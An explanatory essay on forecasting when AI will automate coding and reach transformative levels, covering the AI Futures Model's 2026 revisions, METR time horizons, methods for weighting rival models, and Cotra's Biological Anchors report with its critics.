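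### The AI Futures Model and its April revision

In December 2025 the group published a new model, the AI Futures Model. It dropped RE-Bench and replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder (AC). It still used time horizons, but to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. In the model, each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the previous doubling. When effective compute grows exponentially, the time horizon grows exponentially if d is 1 and superexponentially if d is below 1. Lifland's median for d was 0.92, slightly closer to exponential growth than the 0.9 in the April 2025 model.

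According to METR, changing d alone can move the date of the first AC anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating d. Titotal and the authors disagree about d, and no other disagreement between them affects the date as much.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5, because METR's new tasks gave a faster trend and new AIs such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also pointed to rapid growth in sales of coding agents, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's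 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put AC in 2028.

A simplified calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's changes mattered more. It starts from an 80% time horizon of one hour, assumes effective compute grows steadily, and leaves out AI's effect on research. A working year is again about 2,000 hours.

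| Assumptions | Months to AC if d = 1 | Months to AC if d = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time 5.5 months, AC needs three years | 69 | 45 |
| Doubling time 4 months, AC needs three years | 50 | 32 |
| Doubling time 4 months, AC needs one year | 44 | 30 |

The faster doubling time accounts for most of the change on either curve. If growth is superexponential, cutting the required time horizon to a third moves the forecast only about two months earlier, because the last doublings are so quick. Uncertainty about what time horizon an AC needs therefore matters less to someone who already accepts superexponential growth.

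Part of the faster doubling time came from METR's change of tasks. When METR re-estimated largely the same AIs with the new tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The new estimate may measure the same progress better, but it isn't evidence that progress had accelerated since December. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence of acceleration because it was a new AI. In January Cotra expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered that much too conservative.

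By August, Lifland and colleagues saw the disagreement over superexponential growth as a huge weakness of the time-horizon method, and had added other ways of estimating when AC would arrive. In November, they moved their dates forward again, mainly because of a METR estimate of the pace of AI research.

### What could tell the curves apart

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a statistical test of the problem titotal had raised. The analyst fitted four curves to METR's newer data, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and all four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches each of two 50% time horizons.

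| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the one in *AI 2027*. Fitting it to the measurements barely moved the estimate of that date from the analyst's initial assumption. A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out AIs from before 2023. Adding them changed little, but it revealed a bend that a single smooth curve can't easily fit.

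METR's own comparison gives the exponential some support. For AIs released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like AI 2027's curve, reaches infinity at a finite date. But a hyperbola, whose exponent is −1, bends far more abruptly than AI 2027's curve, whose exponent is about −6.6, so the hyperbola's poor fit is weak evidence against AI 2027's curve.

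The recent acceleration has at least three possible explanations. The doubling time may be shrinking continuously, as superexponential growth requires. It may instead have dropped once and settled at a new constant, or it may be about to lengthen again. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning, in which companies train AI by rewarding successful attempts, gave a temporary boost. Growth in time horizons had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. The author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase that share so quickly.

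These explanations predict different doubling times over the next few years. A steady 89 days would favour a single drop, while successive doublings of 89, 80 and 72 days would favour the curve in which doubling times keep shrinking. METR ran short of sufficiently long tasks just as the curves began to separate. Distinguishing them requires many more tasks that take weeks, and measuring how long people need for such tasks takes weeks of skilled labour per attempt.

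Longer tasks won't be enough if doubling a task's length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, but rose steadily outside that range. An AI can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability improved steadily, time horizons would grow faster while AIs crossed this range, then return to their earlier rate of growth. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential so far. Their method offers a direct test of Lifland's argument, because if long tasks mostly draw on the same few skills, difficulty should also level off among tasks of weeks and months.

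Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning particularly well. If time horizons for tasks that depend on judgement don't also start growing faster, that would suggest the acceleration comes from a training method rather than a general tendency for long tasks to become easier.

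### Publishing a model built on judgement

titotal didn't object to rough models as intellectual exercises. The objection was to presenting one as rigorous research, attaching it to a gripping story and promoting it to an audience that might base life decisions on it. Almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks. In physics, titotal argued, a model needs either strong theoretical reasons or a good record against data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. Adding parameters made matters worse, because METR's graph then had only 11 points, and the full model had at least nine adjustable numbers.

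The forecasters replied that nobody can avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school relies on some view of when AI will transform legal work, even if that view is only that the question can be ignored. They argued that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and that leaving a factor out of the model just moves it into the forecaster's unstated adjustments.

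The dispute mostly supports publishing the model. titotal could find a nine-month error because the authors had released their code, which a bare statement that superhuman coders might arrive in 2027 would not have allowed. Including a parameter for the shape of the curve also made the disagreement specific enough for others to test. But these benefits depend on readers knowing which numbers come from measurements and which from the authors' intuition. The April 2025 write-up often left this unclear, and the authors later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. A single median date hides the same distinction, so a model like this is more useful when its authors show the date for several values of d.

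## Putting weights on rival models

Several values of d give several dates, and a reader still has to decide how much to believe each one. Anyone comparing a compute-based model with a survey or an extrapolated trend has the same problem. A model weight is the share of belief that a forecaster gives to one model among several. The weights add up to one, and the simplest combined forecast multiplies each model's probability by its weight and adds the results. If one model gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 10%, equal weights produce

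0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45

Giving the first model three-quarters of the weight would raise the answer to 62.5%, and giving it one-quarter would lower the answer to 27.5%.

### Bayesian model averaging

In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster gives each model a prior weight before looking at the data, then multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With M₁, M₂ and so on for the models,

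new weight of M₁ = P(data | M₁) × P(M₁) / [P(data | M₁) × P(M₁) + P(data | M₂) × P(M₂) + …]

If two models start at 50% each, and the observed data had a probability of 6% under the first and 2% under the second, the first model's weight rises to 75%.

The method assumes that one of the candidate models is true. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain that when none of them is true, all the weight still moves to the single model closest to the truth as data accumulate, however wrong that model may be.

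Suppose one model gives a 90% probability to every event it forecasts, while another always gives 50%, and the two start with equal weight. Three of the first four events happen. The probability of that record is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.073, under the first model and 0.5⁴, or 0.063, under the second, so the first gets 54% of the weight. After forty events with the same success rate it has 82%, and after 400 it has almost all of it. The combined forecast is then 90% for events that happen 75% of the time, so collecting more data has made it less accurate.

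The weights also depend on how uncertain each modeller was about the parameters. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 but has a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's weight by about 10 or 100. This happens because P(data | M) is an average over all the parameter values the prior allows, and a wider prior includes more values that fit badly. A model with a cautious, wide range for d could therefore get less weight than a rival with a narrow one, even if both fit the data equally well.

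### Stacking

Stacking drops the assumption that one model is true. The forecaster looks for the mixture of models that would have predicted past data best. With w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to one, the rule is to choose the weights that maximise

average over past outcomes of ln(w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first model gave to an outcome after the analyst fitted the model to all the other outcomes. Leaving that outcome out stops a model from getting a higher weight by memorising it.

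In the two-model example, stacking gives 62.5% of the weight to the confident model and 37.5% to the other. The combined forecast is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5, or 75%, which is exactly right, although neither model gives that number. The weights stay the same after 40 or 400 events.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data. When none of the candidate models was true, stacking did best except in some very small samples. They also tested the case Bayesian model averaging is designed for, where the true model is among the candidates. With enough data, almost every other method found the true model, but Bayesian model averaging did poorly because of the priors on the parameters.

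Stacking needs a long record. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive performance became unreliable when a model had fewer than five observations per parameter. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), so by that standard fitting it would take at least 165 observations. Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 AIs to work with, and no past outcomes exist for the arrival of AGI. A forecaster can stack models on their short-range predictions, but must then assume that the best model for next year is also the best for the next twenty years.

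### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have combined forecasts for more than fifty years and have repeatedly found that a simple average does as well as, or better than, carefully estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

One explanation, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits to Smith and Wallis, is that estimating the weights adds errors of its own. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with typical sizes s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1.2. The weight on the first that minimises the expected squared error is

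w = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²) = 1.44 / 2.44 = 0.59

This weight gives an expected squared error of 0.59, only about 3% lower than the 0.61 from equal weights. But s₁ and s₂ have to be estimated from past errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimated weight does worse on average than equal weights until each forecaster has a record of about thirty forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports Elliott's more general result that the possible gains from optimal weights are often too small to make up for estimation error.

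The best weights may also change over time. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists structural breaks among the puzzle's causes, since weights that suited the old conditions can be wrong for the new ones. It also cites Huang and Lee's suggestion that candidate forecasts often contain little information about the outcome. The forecasts then differ little in quality, so the best weights are close to equal.

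*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation, which is that the usual statistical tests can hardly distinguish one set of weights from another. Variation in the component models' errors hides the effect of the weights unless the two sets are very different. If this is right, a tie between equal and estimated weights is weak evidence that equal weights are as good.

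Most of this evidence comes from economic series with many past outcomes. AI timelines have none, which strengthens the case for equal weights in one respect, because nobody can estimate better weights from the record. But equal weighting depends on what the forecaster counts as a separate model. With three variants of a compute-based model and one survey, the compute-based approach would get 75% of the weight, or 50% if the variants were counted as one model.

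### Averaging probabilities, log-odds or dates

Forecasters must also decide what to average. The 45% in the opening example is an average of probabilities. Another common choice is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4 and 10% is odds of 1/9, and log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Averaging log-odds with equal weights is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

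√(4 × 1/9) = 2/3, which is a probability of 40%

A forecaster can also average the two models' dates by taking the mean of their 10% dates, the mean of their medians, and so on.

A full example needs a probability for every year. Suppose the odds that AGI arrives within t years after 2026 are (t/2)² in a fast model and (t/12)² in a slow one. At t = 4, these odds give the same probabilities of 80% and 10% by 2030.

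| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Years to 10% | Years to median | Years to 90% | Chance of waiting over 36 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 80% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.3% |
| Slow model | 10% | 4.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 10% |
| Average of probabilities | 45% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 24.5 | 5% |
| Average of log-odds | 40% | 1.6 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 2% |
| Average of dates | 25% | 2.3 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 4% |

Averaging probabilities gives the widest range because it keeps the early tail of the fast model and the late tail of the slow one. Averaging log-odds instead brings forward the date by which the probability reaches 90% by almost ten years. The median stays the same, but only because there are two models with equal weights. If the slow model has three-quarters of the weight, the median is 8.8 years from averaging probabilities, 7.7 from averaging log-odds and 9.5 from averaging dates.

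Whether to average probabilities or dates depends on what the models represent. If they are rival sets of assumptions and only one set can hold, the law of total probability requires averaging their probabilities. Averaging dates makes more sense for several rough measurements of one quantity, like readings from several thermometers. For models that contradict each other, it can produce a median date that fits neither. In the example, the chance of arrival by year seven is 92% under the fast model and 25% under the slow model.

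Averaging log-odds is useful for combining forecasts from people who have already weighed all the evidence they know of, but it gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. If one forecast is 50% and the other is 0.1%, averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3%. A model that gives a probability of exactly zero forces the combined forecast to zero, however little weight it has, which is a bad way to treat a model that might be wrong.

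### Models that share data or authors

All these rules can go wrong when the models are not separate sources of evidence. In one simulation, Yao and colleagues repeatedly added copies of one slightly wrong model to a list of eight. With Bayesian model averaging, that model's weight grew and the forecasts got worse. With stacking, the forecasts did not change, because a duplicate adds no new way to combine the models. A forecaster without enough data for stacking can get a similar result by giving each family of models one weight and dividing it among the members.

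Dependence also makes an average look more accurate than it is. If n models have errors of typical size s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then

expected squared error of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging three models with independent errors cuts the squared error to a third of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it only to 87%, and adding more equally correlated models could never bring it below 80%.

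AI timelines have many such links. A commenter on the forum version of Epoch's review of forecasts pointed out that Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, two of the forecasters it covers, influence each other heavily in conversation, and that other forecasters in the review had already taken Cotra's Biological Anchors report into account. Suspecting an echo chamber, the commenter gave much more weight to models that don't use current AI research and rely on historical rates. That is a reasonable response to double counting, but it only helps if those models are accurate enough to deserve the weight.

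### Epoch AI's weights

That review is the best-documented attempt to weight published AI timeline models. Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. It rescaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged them across the eight. The forecasts are as of 2022.

| Model | Starting point | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
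|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | 50% | 14%, 83% | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | How long researchers have tried without success | 28% | 8%, 50% | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps in economic growth | 16% | 4%, 29% | 8% |
| Insights-based model | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | 3% | 0%, 15% | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | When a computer could run a copy of a human brain | 3% | 0%, 7% | 25% |

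The weighted average of the models' probabilities is 29% by 2050. The strongest supporter of Biological Anchors, who gave it 83% of the weight, would get about 41% from the same five models. The colleague who gave it 14% would get 16%, and equal weights would give 20%. Most of the difference between these figures comes from the weight on Biological Anchors.

Epoch AI published a slightly different answer, 27%, because it averaged smooth curves it had fitted to each model's figures. The fitting had a larger relative effect on the combined chance by 2030, which came out at 8%. This matches the highest of the five models, although the listed figures average about 6%. Epoch AI warned that the result depended even more on the aggregation method than on the weights. Its average of probabilities had a median of 2089. Averaging the models' median dates would have given an answer after 2100, and the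 insights-based model, with a median beyond 3000, would have added almost thirty years to the average wait despite its weight of only 3%.

The review weighted people's forecasts separately. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong tournament records, got 40% of the weight, Metaculus 23%, Cotra's personal forecast 17%, Karnofsky 12% and the AI Impacts survey 8%. For these, Epoch AI averaged log-odds, reasoning that the forecasters had already considered everything they knew, whereas each model starts from its own assumptions. The combined forecast had a median of 2045, about 44 years earlier than the models' median.

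Using different rules for models and people is sensible, but rescaling the weights removed an important possibility, that none of the models is accurate. Suppose someone thinks one model has a 20% chance of being essentially accurate and another has a 10% chance. After rescaling, the weights are 67% and 33%, and the 70% chance that neither is accurate has disappeared. Epoch AI cited the law of total probability as its reason for averaging the models' probabilities, but that law requires a forecast for this case too. Epoch AI did caution that its weights showed only how much its staff trusted each model relative to the others. The combined dates are likewise best read as a summary of five models, not as anyone's belief about AGI.

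### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder (AC) requires. The group now assigns weights to three "anchors", each a measurable trend that it extrapolates to the level expected at AC.

The time-horizon anchor extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete. The uplift anchor extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The revenue anchor extrapolates the leading AI developer's annual revenue against AI capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the group estimates that the index is rising by 15 points a year.

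Each author chose his own weights, and all three gave uplift the most. Kokotajlo put 49.9% on uplift, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog who quoted the model's website. That leaves about half for time horizon and revenue together. The authors prefer uplift because they have a clearer idea of what level would correspond to AC and expect its growth to stay closer to exponential as effective compute increases, though they consider time horizons easier to measure. Revenue is the least direct indicator of coding ability.

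Readers had particular doubts about revenue because it can change even when AI's capabilities don't. It can rise because more firms adopt AI or because suppliers lend them the money to do so, and it can fall if competing companies cut their prices. The authors acknowledge the problem and allow for it in their parameters. Although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, they expected a slowdown and used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year. If AC corresponded to thirty times today's revenue, revenue would reach that level in about 18 months at tenfold annual growth and in about 25 months at fivefold.

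METR's simpler timelines model has eight parameters and avoids time horizons because its author suspected that they are too poorly defined to settle whether growth is superexponential. He expected even rough estimates of uplift to give much tighter forecasts.

The group averages the probabilities from its anchors. This is cautious, because the anchors are more like three measurements of one quantity than three rival theories, and averaging would keep the full spread between them if they disagreed.

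### Working through the uplift forecast

The authors also published a simplified version of the uplift method. It assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at regular intervals, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. With U₀ for uplift today and D for the doubling time in months,

months to AC = D × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues got May 2028.

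Kokotajlo considered 1.04 to be roughly a lower bound on today's uplift. It comes from a METR study that put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this range too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. At 1.04, the excess over 1 must grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months, so AC arrives in the spring of 2030. METR published the study in February, and if 1.04 is taken as February's value, the count starts then and AC arrives six months earlier.

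| Uplift today | Months to AC, doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months, AC at 32x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 31 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 23 | 36 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

The last column uses the uplift at AC from the full AI Futures Model. The authors lowered it to 20 because the model doesn't allow for companies using AI on tasks where it is less efficient than people. This changes the date by about four months in every row, so the endpoint matters much less than today's uplift. The dates in the whole table span little more than three years, compared with about two decades for plausible values of d, so METR's argument for using uplift holds up well here.

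However, the evidence on today's uplift conflicts. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI may well write longer code for the same job. Still, 1.04 looks very low for a leading AI company by the summer of 2026.

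The doubling time is less certain than it looks. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually capable AI, Claude Mythos Preview. They argued that respondents' tendency to exaggerate wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless that tendency grew. But the first figure is a median among thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the change may come from differences in who answered and how Anthropic summarised the answers. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

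A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned the endpoint, arguing that a company would give up its engineers only if AI could work without them, and that no speedup of human engineers proves it can. The reply in the comments was that AI takes over the work gradually, so uplift indicates how much is left. This is plausible as long as every task AI takes over adds to uplift, but it would fail if the last few tasks, such as deciding what to build, proved much harder than the rest. Halstead raised a similar possibility, that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and eventually limit uplift.

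### When three methods agree

Agreement among the three anchors made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in his forecast for AC. How much more confident he should be depends on how often the anchors would agree if they were wrong.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the methods are sound, and that sound methods would agree this closely 60% of the time. If unsound methods would agree this closely only 10% of the time, by coincidence, the agreement raises the chance that the methods are sound to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If a shared source of error would make unsound methods agree this closely 50% of the time, the chance rises only to 55%.

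The anchors do have separate data. METR's tasks, surveys of engineers and company accounts are unlikely to contain the same measurement error. But each anchor also needs a guess about the level that corresponds to AC. Someone who already expects AC in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo did in April, can easily choose an uplift and a revenue that fit that date without calculating anything. He and his co-authors acknowledged this kind of bias. The AI Futures Project also disclosed in a footnote that Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

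Kokotajlo's fourth method was to measure how fast events were moving compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method adds less evidence than it seems to, because the comparison includes estimates of uplift and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario.

Sharing a method didn't bring the authors' own forecasts together. These were their all-things-considered dates for AC in August, according to Lifland and colleagues.

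| Author | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians differ by about two years and the 90% dates by forty. All three authors used the same anchors and equations, so most of the gap must come from their parameters and their adjustments for what the model omits. When one author's three methods agree, we learn little about the judgements on which he and his colleagues differ.

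The anchors also share the model's equations, including those for how much AI speeds up research on the way to AC. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), lower estimates of this speedup before full automation were a significant reason its dates for automated coding moved three to five years later.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the estimate is nearly right, the August model was much too slow in a part that all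 three anchors shared, so the mistake would not have made them disagree.

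## The Biological Anchors forecast, from 2020 to 2026

Like the AI Futures Project's August model, the Biological Anchors report had a mistake in a part that all its estimates shared. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra combined six estimates of how much computation advanced AI would need. The highest was ten trillion times the lowest, but she turned all of them into dates using much the same forecast of algorithmic progress, and algorithms improved far faster than she forecast.

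Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy was about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* explains that she asked the narrower question of when a developer could afford enough computation to train a single AI model with that much impact. She divided this into how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when somebody could pay for it.

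### Six estimates of the computation needed

The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra based her estimate on it. Scott Alexander explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal about once a second. Each signal takes roughly one operation, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times as many. At ten operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, such an AI would have about 10¹⁵ parameters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹.

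Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra estimated from the behaviour of earlier AIs that training a model of this size would take about 10³⁰ operations multiplied by its effective horizon in seconds. The effective horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made an AI better or worse. It might be a second for playing a slot machine and ten years for starting a company. Nobody knew how long it would be for transformative AI, so Cotra used three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand. (METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task that a finished AI can complete.)

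The first of her other three anchors, the lifetime anchor, counts the computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, the total is 10²⁴ operations, hardly more than GPT-3's training used. Cotra raised the estimate considerably, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons: 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ operations a second for each animal, about the rate of a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes that an AI needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but that feedback on each change takes years.

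| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a child | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | Parameters match the bytes in the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
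| Evolution | Training repeats the work of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, while Alexander's summary reverses these weights. The weights add up to 90% in both versions, because Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. Counted from the top of the table, the weights reach the halfway point within the medium-horizon anchor. GPT-3's training had taken about 10²³ operations, so the gap in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude.

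### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. At that price, the genome anchor's 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, so Cotra's forecast depended on three trends that would make training more affordable.

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, the amount would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. (The Manhattan Project cost about 0.5% of American GDP at its height.) The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Prices had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she had heard promising reports about new chips. Better algorithms would also halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

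The trends multiply. By 2040, spending would have doubled seven and a half times from $1 billion, to about $180 billion. Prices would have halved eight times since 2020, so a dollar would buy 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If algorithms had also improved by eight doublings, or 256-fold, the largest training run would be worth

1.8 × 10¹¹ × 2.6 × 10¹⁹ × 256 ≈ 1.2 × 10³³ operations

with the algorithms of 2020. That is just enough for the genome anchor's median, but only about a twenty-fifth of the medium-horizon anchor's.

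Combining all the anchors, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra (2022) wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that these results were close to her all-things-considered view at the time, because other approaches to the question did little to change it.

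### What Cotra warned about

Cotra (2020) released the forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines*. She said she had concentrated on the structure of the framework, and warned that her estimates were still in flux, that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs, and that there might be errors. She asked readers not to spread the main charts on social media.

She also thought the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI within a few years, because obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that had enough computation. Late in the century, she thought the model's estimate was probably too low, because by then researchers would have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She considered the effective horizon the most uncertain input.

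She also acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Alexander reproduces the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Her chief source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition programs. The best program of 2019 needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, the best of 2012, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

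Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that many researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, while nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Such an AI might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She acknowledged that this adjustment was a matter of judgement and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

### Yudkowsky's objection

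The best-known criticism is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He said forecasters can graph only the first of these.

Yudkowsky's main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached his estimate of that power in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. A defender of Cotra could answer that Moravec overlooked the computation needed for training, which she included. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic, because brains and computers use computation as differently as they use energy.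 A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He therefore thought the brain's total computation was no use for forecasting AI.

The comparison with energy goes too far. AIs had become more capable as developers trained them with more computation, and wattage has no such measured connection to ability. But this connection shows only that more computation helps. It doesn't show that 10³⁴ operations would be enough, and the anchors are meant to estimate how much is enough.

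Yudkowsky also argued that the report's errors were more likely to make its date too late than too early. He reasoned that developers look for methods that need fewer resources and that knowledge mostly accumulates, so within thirty years they would probably find a way to build AGI with much less computation than Cotra estimated. She had allowed for better algorithms, but he doubted that a steady rate of improvement could represent a new method. By his calculation, her rate implied that the techniques of 2006 could match any AI of 2021 if they had about fifty times as much computation, which he found absurd.

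Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, responded with a comparison from computer chess, which Astral Codex Ten reprints. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about fifty times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the same win more than a thousand times cheaper. This suggests that hardware matters more, but software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly reach it however much was spent on hardware. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the standard chosen. Cotra had based her rate on programs matching a 2012 result, and Christiano's example suggested that progress at the frontier might be much faster.

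### Which inputs mattered

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on just one or two inputs. The complaint was mainly about Moore's law, here the assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper. Fixing hardware at 2020 prices lowered the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to 34%. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. As quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist objected to Cotra spending her time on the wrong things, not to her openness about it.

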